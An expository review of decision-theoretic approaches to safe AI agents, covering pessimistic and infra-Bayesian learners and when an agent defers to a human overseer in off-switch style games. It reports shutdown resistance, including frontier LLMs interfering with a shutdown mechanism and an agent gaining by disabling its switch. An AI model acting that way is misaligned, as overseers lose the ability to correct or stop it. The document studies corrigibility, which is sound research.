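Kosoy's agent can delegate an action to an advisor, who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. In the example, one delegation is enough, because whatever the advisor does must be safe. In general, the agent uses Thompson sampling, following the best policy for one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it has not ruled out, the advisor might have taken that action. Otherwise it delegates. If the agent plans over a period 10,000 times as long, the bound on its regret grows by a factor of 1,000, and the typical number of delegations by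 a factor of only 10. The theorem assumes a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which is true.

### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that can have an infinite list of world-models. The agent has one prior over world-models and another over models of a mentor, and updates both by Bayes' rule. Before each action, it selects world-models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward under those models, a figure called the *pessimistic value*.

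Suppose three world-models have posterior probabilities of 70%, 20% and 6%, and many others share the remaining 4%. On a scale from 0 to 1, a shortcut is worth 0.9 under the first model, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third. The usual route is worth 0.5 under all models. An ordinary Bayesian agent takes the shortcut, which is worth at least 0.79 on average. With β = 0.85, the pessimist keeps only the first two models and also takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, it also keeps the third model and takes the usual route.

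An agent this cautious would never try anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it what works. At each step, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its posteriors and estimates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero. For example, if the estimate is 0.7, the pessimistic value is 0.5 and the random amount is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the mentor chooses with probability 10%.

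Cohen and Hutter see a risk in relying on a person to block bad plans, as the off-switch game does, because people may not recognize a dangerous plan, even one they would never have carried out themselves.

They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy is eventually worth at least as much as the mentor's and the probability of asking goes to zero. They also prove a safety result. Let E be any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

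1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world, and c times w is the prior probability of an imaginary world that is identical to it until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterward.

Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the twin from the true world, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps the twin among its models, and any action that would cause E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent prefers any action with a positive value, and if there is none, it leaves the choice to the mentor. The designers don't have to know how to define E, but some program must be able to recognize it without using much more computing power than the world-models do.

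The required β can be very close to 1. Suppose w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand. To be 99% sure of avoiding E, the agent has to consider models that cover all but one part in 100 billion of its posterior. Cohen and Hutter address this by letting the mentor act alone for a while first and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. If that raises w to 50%, the agent can ignore about five parts in a million.

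The theorem also covers harmless events. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave its thousandth action to the mentor, because it has never taken a thousandth action before. The agent can still do better than the mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however high β is.

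All these results assume that the true world and the mentor's actual policy are in the agent's classes of models. Cohen and Hutter can make the first assumption nearly harmless by using the very wide class behind Solomonoff's prior, but then nobody can compute the posterior. With a smaller class, pessimism may not help. If the food inspector considers only her two kinds of kitchen, after five positive strips even β = 0.999 leaves her with a single model, the careless kitchen, so her "worst case" is the same mistake an ordinary Bayesian would make.

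### Hypotheses with gaps

Kosoy and Alexander Appel started from the opposite assumption, that the true world is never in the class. They introduced their framework, *infra-Bayesianism*, in a series of online posts in 2020.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives two arguments that no agent can have an exact model of a world that includes it. The first is a paradox, since the agent could look up what the model predicts it will do and then do something else. The second is that an agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent, but a world that contains the agent takes at least as much. Reflective oracles can avoid the paradox for agents that model one another, but Kosoy considers them fragile because the agents must agree on an oracle in advance.

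A reader commenting on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objects that an agent can learn which hypothesis is true without being able to compute it. Suppose a machine takes any network and always reports either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, or always the size of the largest group with no links. Both sizes are very hard to compute for large networks, but the agent can find out which one the machine reports by showing it ten points that are all linked. The answer will be 10 in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply accepts this but calls such cases contrived, and adds that it would be very surprising if people could write down a class of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn and that also contains an exact description of the universe. This seems right, although it makes the claim a matter of practical likelihood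 rather than logic.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. One example is the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in an endless sequence is 0. This hypothesis is the credal set of all distributions that give those zeros a probability of 1, whatever they imply about the odd-numbered bits. It can be true even if the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern that no computer could work out.

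Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, asked why an ordinary Bayesian couldn't just average over the credal set. Kosoy answered that averaging would produce definite forecasts for the odd-numbered bits, restoring the false certainty that the credal set was meant to avoid.

The agent has a prior over hypotheses of this kind. With weight wᵢ on credal set Cᵢ, it chooses the policy with the highest value of

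V = Σ wᵢ · min over p in Cᵢ of E_p[u]

An infra-Bayesian agent averages across hypotheses, as a Bayesian would, and uses the maxmin rule only within each one. Several hypotheses can be true at once. For example, one may describe the even-numbered bits of a sequence and another the odd-numbered bits.

### The two-question bet

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a bet on one of two yes–no questions to show what this changes. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other. A powerful predictor called Omega picks one of the questions. The player can bet on its answer, winning 1.1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, or decline.

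Bob is an ordinary Bayesian who assumes that his bet doesn't influence the truth. Whatever he believes about how Omega picks the question, yes or no must seem at least 50% likely to him, so betting seems worth at least 0.05 and he accepts. But Omega can foresee what he would say to each question, and he would be right about both only a quarter of the time. In all other cases, Omega asks a question that he gets wrong. His real expected payoff is

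0.25 · 1.1 − 0.75 · 1 = −0.475

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every distribution that Bob might have adopted, including those in which Omega's choice of question depends on the answers. If she plans to say yes to both questions, her plan is worth −0.475 under a distribution in which Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one. For any other pair of answers, some other distribution is just as bad. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution, so she declines.

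The example depends on Omega predicting the player's answer. If either player could answer by flipping a coin that Omega couldn't predict, the bet would be worth 0.05 whichever question Omega asked.

Bob could also avoid losing money by giving up his assumption about cause and effect and treating the truth as if it depended on his bet, but this would give him a strange picture of the world.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

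Ingrid's caution can backfire when she learns something, as it did for the maxmin agent that updated each distribution in its set separately. That agent gave up a good bet on a fair coin after hearing whether the coin had landed the same way as a second coin of unknown bias.

Infra-Bayesian updating keeps track of what the plan would have earned if the news had been different. Each member of the set is now a distribution p, scaled by a number λ, together with a constant b. It gives a plan the value

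λ · E_p[u] + b

After an observation, the agent removes from p the cases it has ruled out and adds to b what the plan would have contributed in those cases.

Suppose the bet on the first coin landing heads again wins 1.1 or loses 1, and the agent's plan is to bet whatever it hears. It then learns that the coins match. These are the values for the two most extreme biases of the second coin:

| Second coin | Bet after the match | Decline after the match |
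|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 | 0 − 0.50 = −0.50 |
| Always tails | −0.50 + 0.55 = 0.05 | 0 + 0.55 = 0.55 |

The second number in each sum is b, the contribution from betting after a mismatch. Betting is worth 0.05 whatever the bias, while declining could be worth −0.50, so the agent sticks to its plan. A final rescaling step doesn't affect the comparison.

In exchange, the agent's beliefs now depend on what it wants. Kosoy points out in the interview that the update depends on the agent's utilities and on what it would have done if the event had not happened.

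### What such an agent can learn

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, or *arms*, as if it were playing slot machines. Each arm has a fixed credal set, which the agent doesn't know. Every time the agent chooses an arm, an adversary may pick any distribution in that arm's set. The agent can't expect to match the best arm in hindsight, so Kosoy measures regret against the best guarantee. After T rounds, it is

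T · max over arms a of min over p in C(a) of E_p[reward] − (expected total reward)

If one arm guarantees an average of 0.4 and another 0.6, the agent should earn about 0.6 per round. For hypothesis classes with a suitable linear structure, Kosoy gives an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on the average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large.

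Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, ask which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn. They call a class learnable if some algorithm's regret over T rounds grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. Learnability depends on how much regret the agent risks among hypotheses it can't yet tell apart. A class is learnable if the agent can make good estimates and this risk shrinks fast enough as those estimates improve. If the risk shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can learn the class.

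Their algorithm makes the estimates by running an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits when the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts stray from the hypothesis's credal set. Another bettor profits when the market's forecasts of reward are too high. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which means none of them can keep profiting forever. With 1,000 hypotheses, the forecasts' total squared distance from a true hypothesis stays below about 12 with 99% probability, however long the agent plays.

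The method improves on earlier regret bounds. For the linear problems in Kosoy's thesis, the bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square. For tasks with several steps per attempt, the bound grows as √T, where T is the number of attempts, while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million attempts, those factors are 1,000 and 10,000, though the other factors in the bounds differ too.

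An agent with low regret under every hypothesis eventually gets about as much reward as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis, even if other true hypotheses guarantee less. But at least one hypothesis in the class still has to be true. Appel and Kosoy describe this as a much weaker form of realizability, which is fair, since a hypothesis that leaves some things unspecified is easier to get right than a complete one.

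These bounds also assume that every round or attempt starts afresh, so no mistake is permanent. Kosoy's 2019 theorem allows traps but requires a complete and true hypothesis on the list. Neither result covers an agent that faces traps and has only partial hypotheses, as a robot in the real world does.

### A first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian learner. In their main experiment, one of two arms pays 1 with a probability of 70% and the other with a probability of 30%. In risky worlds, the better-looking arm sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gives no probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents start with either 99% or 1%. The median regret at the end of a run was as follows:

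| Worlds that are risky | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian, 99% prior on risky | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | not tested | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, 65% of the runs with the wrong prior hit the catastrophe, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a regret of 39.6. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret there, so the agent typically pulled that arm 99 times.

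Aryal and colleagues describe the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior as misspecified. But the agent gave risky worlds a probability of 1%, so its hypotheses included the true one, and only their prior probabilities were wrong. The experiment shows the value of caution under ambiguity, but it doesn't test an agent whose hypotheses are all false.

They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which an open box holds $1 and a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take the closed box alone. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched to doing so at exactly that accuracy. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

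### How much to leave open

The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees nothing. The inspector could use a milder version that leaves only the behavior of her strips open, which covers contamination even if she never thinks of it.

Suppose she tests five dishes per restaurant, half of all kitchens are careful, and closing is again worth 10 for a careless kitchen and −20 for a careful one. If the strips work as described, closing after any positive result is worth about 2.87 per restaurant. If the strips can do anything, then in the worst case every careful kitchen tests positive and every careless one negative, and the same plan is worth −10. With a weight of 10% on the open hypothesis, the plan is worth

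0.9 · 2.87 − 0.1 · 10 = 1.58

so she still closes after five positives, even if the strips are dirty. With a weight above about 22%, she never closes a restaurant at all. To do better, she would need a narrower hypothesis, perhaps that at most one batch of strips in ten is bad, and she can't write that down without thinking of bad batches.

Critics suspect that this happens in any realistic task. A hypothesis that guarantees a self-driving car a safe trip has to rule out so many kinds of accident that it may be almost as detailed as a complete model. Defenders answer that one can start from detailed hypotheses that are too complex to use, and replace each with a simpler one that must be true if the detailed one is. But the simpler hypotheses may still be too vague to guarantee anything useful.

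The worst-case rule may also make the agent too timid. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the agent knows only that one arm pays off between 30% and 70% of the time and the other between 40% and 80%. It always pulls the second, whose worst case is better. If the true rates are 70% and 40%, it earns an average of 0.3 less per round than it could, forever, however often the first arm pays off. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive to lure the agent.

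A better reply is that the agent has only one hypothesis here. If it also considered the hypothesis that the first arm pays at least 60% of the time, a learning algorithm like Appel and Kosoy's could learn to rely on that guarantee. Likewise, an agent that can learn an upper limit on how often bridges collapse doesn't have to plan as if the next bridge will collapse. How timid the agent is therefore depends on its list of hypotheses, which someone still has to supply.

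Computation is the hardest problem at present. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm isn't efficient, and they leave open whether any fast algorithm can achieve √T regret in tasks with several steps. In 2021 Kosoy hoped that a special logic for writing hypotheses might make them easier to compute with, but had not proved it. The program by Aryal and colleagues handles only small problems in which each decision is independent of the others. This gap is awkward because the theory starts from the agent's limited computing power. An agent that can't do the calculations has to approximate them, and the guarantees don't necessarily hold for the approximation.

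## Which responses give an agent a reason to accept correction

An agent that plans for the worst case may still ignore the person who is supposed to correct it, because even a cautious agent accepts correction only if it expects to do better by deferring than by going ahead. A hypothetical case with one act and one overseer makes it easy to compare the responses on this point.

### A test case

Suppose an agent is considering an act that is worth 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. Stopping is worth 0. The agent can go ahead, or it can defer to a human overseer, who sees whether the act is good or bad but makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting is worth

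10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If the agent defers, it gains 10 when the overseer approves a good act and loses 10 when she approves a bad one, so deferring is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

The agent defers only if its confidence in the act, p, is no greater than its confidence in the overseer, 1 − e. Otherwise, acting is better than deferring.

Let p be 0.97 and e be 0.05. Acting is then worth 9.4 and deferring 9.2, so a standard Bayesian agent acts. She is right 95% of the time, but her answer changes what the agent does only when she refuses. By the agent's numbers, she mistakenly refuses a good act in 4.85% of cases and rightly refuses a bad one in 2.85%, so 63% of her refusals are mistakes. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) makes the general point that a critic's overall reliability is a poor guide to its reliability when it disagrees with the agent.

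In Agolli's example, an agent uses sound reasoning to find a real security flaw in software. A reviewer with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but doesn't point to any error. Agolli argues that such a warning can justify checking the conclusion without justifying dropping it. The test case supports this. After a refusal, acting is still worth 2.6 to the agent, but a perfect check followed by the right choice is worth 6.3, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 3.7 for the check.

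All of this depends on the 97% being accurate. Suppose that only 80% of the acts in which the agent has this much confidence are actually good. Then 83% of the overseer's refusals are right, and deferring is worth 7.5, compared with 6 for acting. The agent can't see this unless it doubts its 97% estimate.

### The same case under each response

The main responses give the following values for the test case:

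| Response | Acting | Deferring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayes | 9.40 | 9.20 | Act |
| Maxmin, 10% contamination of p | 7.46 | 8.23 | Defer |
| Maxmin, 10% contamination of p and e | 7.46 | 7.28 | Act |
| Multiplier rule, λ = 10 | 8.25 | 8.67 | Defer |
| Learning rate of 0.5 for p | 7.01 | 8.00 | Defer |
| Learning rate of 0.5 for p and e | 7.01 | 6.64 | Act |
| New harmful possibility, weight 5% | 8.43 | 8.72 | Defer |

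With a 10% contamination of p, the lowest probability that the act is good is 0.873. This lowers the value of acting more than the value of deferring, because the overseer would catch most of the extra bad acts, so the agent defers. If the agent also allows for a 10% contamination of e, the overseer's error rate could be as high as 0.145, and the agent goes back to acting. Increasing both contaminations doesn't make it defer. The worst case for either choice is a loss of 10, so both values fall in the same way, and acting remains better than deferring until the agent prefers to stop altogether.

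The multiplier rule allows for error in the whole model, including the overseer's error rate, and still favors deferring when λ is between about 1.6 and 18.8. Below that range, the agent simply stops. The agent defers because most of the overseer's mistakes are refusals of good acts, which only forgo a gain, while the agent's own mistakes cause a loss of 10. If stopping a good act also caused a loss of 10, as it might if someone switched off an autopilot in flight, no value of λ would make the agent defer.

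The learning rate has a similar effect. Suppose the agent started from an even prior and saw evidence that favors the act by about 32 to 1. With a rate of 0.5, the odds fall to their square root, about 5.7 to 1, which puts p at 0.85. The agent then defers, but twice as much evidence brings p back to 0.97. If the agent also learned the overseer's 95% reliability from evidence, the same rate lowers that figure to about 81%, which is below 0.85, so the agent acts.

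If the agent thinks of a new way for the act to do harm, it defers if it gives that possibility a weight of at least 2.1%. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine what that weight should be. The overseer must also be able to recognize the harm. If she is as unaware of it as the agent was and would approve the act, deferring is no better than acting, whatever weight the agent gives the harm.

An infra-Bayesian agent can defer without describing the harm. It does so if it assigns at least 2.1% probability to a hypothesis that leaves the act's effects unspecified but fixes the overseer's error rate at 5%. If the hypothesis also leaves her error rate unspecified, the agent never defers. A model check doesn't provide a new value for p, so the agent needs a separate instruction for what to do when its model fails the check, like the one that makes Milli and colleagues' robot obey.

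Doubt therefore leads an agent to defer only if it doubts its own model more than it doubts the overseer, or if her mistakes do less harm than its own. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes similar conditions for the off-switch game. A general doubt such as "my model may be wrong" doesn't meet these conditions by itself, because the agent's estimate of the overseer comes from the same model.

### Agents that would rather not ask

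One of Neth's two objections to the idea that uncertainty will make machines defer is that an agent may not want to learn what people prefer. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it. An agent with imprecise probabilities may avoid evidence because of dilation, in which learning makes its probabilities less precise.

In the test case, a maxmin agent can prefer not to ask the overseer, even when the answer is free. Suppose p is 0.6 and the agent knows only that the overseer's error rate e is between 5% and 50%. Acting at once is worth 2. If the agent asked first, it would act after a yes and stop after a no, because a no could mean that the act is 93% likely to be bad. But if the overseer is only guessing (e = 50%), this plan is worth just 1, so the agent prefers to act without asking. A Bayesian agent with any single error rate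 in that range would never turn down a free answer. Infra-Bayesian updating removes the maxmin agent's reason to avoid the answer, but its best plan is then to act whatever the answer is.

A Bayesian agent that isn't certain it will update correctly may refuse free information too, and Neth thinks real machines shouldn't be certain of this. Exact and approximate conditionalization are both NP-hard, so no known method does either efficiently in every large problem. Machines are also physical systems that can malfunction. However, Neth's argument shows only that such an agent should refuse information in *some* situations, not that these are common. Neth answers that a single refusal could have irreversible consequences, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect refusals to be rare.

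*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further exceptions to Good's theorem on free information, including cases where the agent's acts change the probabilities of the states. A robot's question might change those probabilities if it changed what the person wants.

Neth's other objection is that the person's signal may be wrong. She may lie or deceive herself, or the robot may mishear her. In Neth's version of the hotel example, a robot thinks that a booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth

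0.9 · (1 − ε) · 45 − 0.1 · ε · 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

so the robot books without asking if ε is more than about 1.2%. A robot that is even surer of the booking tolerates even fewer errors.

This robot meets all the conditions of Good's theorem and still doesn't defer, because the theorem is about learning her answer and then choosing freely, whereas deferring means accepting a no. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.7, while hearing her answer and then choosing is worth 40, because the robot will book regardless of what she says. As Neth observes, the off-switch game was meant to spare designers the task of specifying people's preferences correctly. If signals can be wrong, designers have to get the robot's prior over those preferences right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

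### Options that a person can't compare

A robot may also overestimate human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a person who first sends the robot a message listing her past choices. In their example, the choices are between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot infers her tastes and then tries a new recipe, keeps the old one or lets her decide.

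The main results match those of the original off-switch game. An uncertain robot defers to someone who never errs. A robot that is certain doesn't defer to someone who makes mistakes, and if asking itself reduces utility at all, it doesn't defer even to someone who is always right.

In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that used only its single best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred to her, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't build robots that rely on point estimates, as ordinary neural networks do. But uncertainty is necessary for deference in this setting, not sufficient. They also assume that the person and the robot share a correct prior over her possible tastes, which they acknowledge is unlikely in practice.

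In a longer paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same three researchers consider what happens when a person has to choose between options she can't compare. Suppose a new recipe beats the old one by 10 on taste and loses by 8 on health. She gives taste and health equal weight on average, but the weights vary from one choice to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The new recipe is better by 1 on average, but she picks the old one about 29% of the time. If the new recipe were better on both taste and health, she would always pick it.

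Her choices are sensible, but they look careless to a robot that assumes a single scale of value. In the test case, an agent with e = 0.29 acts without asking once p exceeds 0.71. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers often collect training data for language models this way, by making people pick one of two answers.

Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let the person say that she can't compare two options. The robot then keeps several utility functions and ranks one option above another only if it is better on all of them, or uses a rule similar to Levi's E-admissibility. If the person makes no errors, no other option is then better than deferring on all the utility functions. But deferring isn't necessarily better than the other options, so the robot may be left with several that it can't rank and no reason to pick deferring. Benavoli and colleagues expect that having more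 utilities to learn will keep robots uncertain and make them defer more often, but don't prove it.

### Private information on both sides

Deferring also has little value if the person doesn't understand why the robot is asking. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the load will probably fall. The operator can't see this, but she knows how much an accident matters to her, which the robot doesn't.

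The retrieval is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it isn't, so on average the retrieval seems worth

0.7 · 430 − 0.3 · 840 = 49

If the robot asks and the operator treats the question as routine, she lets the robot proceed. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls. The robot expects this operator to approve everything, so deferring to her would lead to the same action with the penalty added.

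If the robot and the operator both understand that it asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops it as soon as it asks. The robot should then ask when it thinks there is at least a 12% chance (100 divided by 840) that she cares about accidents. If that chance is 50%, this arrangement is worth an average of 96 more per retrieval than never asking. The 12% threshold doesn't depend on how likely she thought a hazard was, because she learns of the hazard from the question.

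Tong also studies repeated rounds. The operator could learn from accidents, since something falls in 90% of hazardous retrievals and never in safe ones. Or the robot could ask even though she will ignore the question this time, so that she takes its next one seriously. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, asking in this way is better than never asking as long as the chance that she cares is above about 13%.

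In Tong's game, the robot is always right about the shelf. If its sensors wrongly showed that the bracket was sound, it wouldn't ask the operator, and the operator can't stop a robot that doesn't ask. A trusted signal therefore solves the problem of an overseer who doesn't listen, but not the problem of a robot with a wrong model.

### Deference as a rule

So far the agent has deferred only when its calculations favored deferring. Designers can also make deference a rule by building a preference for it into the agent's goals. In the test case, neither acting nor stopping can beat deferring by more than 10, whatever p and e are, so an agent that gets a bonus of more than 10 for deferring will always defer.

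With the original numbers, the rule loses 0.2 per decision, but it gains 1.5 if only 80% of the acts are really good. It therefore produces a net gain on average if designers see more than about a 12% chance that the true figure is 80% rather than the agent's 97%. The agent doesn't have to share their doubt. This is the main advantage of a rule over a conclusion the agent reaches using a model that may be wrong, because the rule can reflect what the designers know about how such models fail.

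*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent with five goals: to wait for the person's decision, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. The goals are weighted so that the task can never outweigh waiting. Nayebi proves that, in a one-round off-switch game, the agent always waits when it can, regardless of what each side knows or how often the person errs.

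A fixed bonus can still fail over many decisions. In the test case, acting without asking gains 0.2 each time, so an agent that could disable its switch once and then act 51 times would gain 10.2, more than a bonus of 10. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a *lexicographic* utility, in which the agent compares options first by obedience to the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so that no number of tasks can outweigh an instruction to shut down.

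They recommend building this priority in instead of having the robot learn it from people's choices. If the data don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown in each case, the robot learns only whether people mostly prefer it on or off, and it may try to prevent or cause a shutdown regardless of what the person wants. Strict priorities work badly for vaguer rules. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else could never drive to fetch coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. An instruction to shut down is clearer, as long as shutting down is safe, such as when a pilot can take over from the autopilot.

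*The Veto Variable* mentions another approach, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the agent has no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time. This wouldn't require the agent to be uncertain about its goals either.

Requiring an agent to defer doesn't guarantee good results. If p is 0.3 and e is 0.6, deferring loses 3 on average, and the agent should stop instead. Nayebi proves that a fully correctable agent can still be harmful, and that a beneficial agent can be impossible to correct. Deference guarantees a benefit only if the person also switches the agent off whenever she expects its action to be worse than doing nothing.

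The agent must also have learned the rule correctly. Nayebi shows that if the errors in the learned goals are small, the probability of breaking the rule is small too. But the bound on that probability depends on the largest error in any situation, including those that never came up in training. Nayebi regards covering enough cases as an ordinary machine-learning problem. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but the original difficulty remains, since nobody can list all the cases in advance.

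Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its language model Claude to behave, is a real example of deference as a priority. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to put safety, including not undermining legitimate human oversight, above its other ethical principles, because training may have left Claude with false beliefs or flawed values that it can't detect. Anthropic wants this priority to hold even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, so in the test case the priority shouldn't depend on p.

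Claude may object through channels that its overseers would accept, so this priority doesn't require complete obedience. It also doesn't cover the people giving orders if, for example, they have stolen the model. Claude therefore still has to judge who its legitimate overseers are, and a false belief about that could lead it to resist them.

### From ideal agents to trained networks

These results are about agents that maximize some kind of expected utility. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the standard design for language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. Designers usually can't set a network's p or λ, and a network may produce requests for permission simply because training rewarded them.

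In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained networks in which an agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while an overseer chooses whether to trust it or step in. In a simple grid world, the agent's original route ran through lava, and when the overseer stepped in, it picked a random move that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask, and the overseer to step in, only near the lava, and the agent reached its goal safely. In a second experiment, two 30-billion-parameter language models played the agent and the overseer in office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. They also learned to coordinate at risky points, and safety violations fell.

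This is good evidence that networks can learn when to defer. But their rewards penalized safety violations as well as asking and stepping in, so the networks could learn which situations were risky without doubting their own models. The results don't show how the networks would respond to a danger that never appeared in training.

In shutdown tests, a network's behavior can depend heavily on wording. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The models were more likely to disobey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* finds that, in the same kind of test, the resistance disappeared in three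 models once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests that the resistance came more from unclear priorities than from a calculated interest in staying on. The off-switch game is also a poor description of this failure, because the fix didn't involve making the models less certain of what people wanted.

A network's stated doubts may not be the ones that guide its behavior. Agolli argues that the process that selects an AI agent's conclusions may use information that the agent can't access when it assesses its own reasoning. Training the selection and the assessment to agree might improve the reasoning, but it might also teach the agent to approve whatever it concludes. Designers therefore can't assume that a model that reports only 80% confidence will act like an agent with p = 0.8.

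The arithmetic of the test case still applies, because it depends on what happens and not on how the agent decides. Developers can measure how often a network is right when it is about to act without deferring (p), and how often its overseers make mistakes in the same situations (e). If p is below 1 − e, the network should defer more than it does. Developers can train it to do so or block the act from outside, but only in the kinds of situations they have tested.
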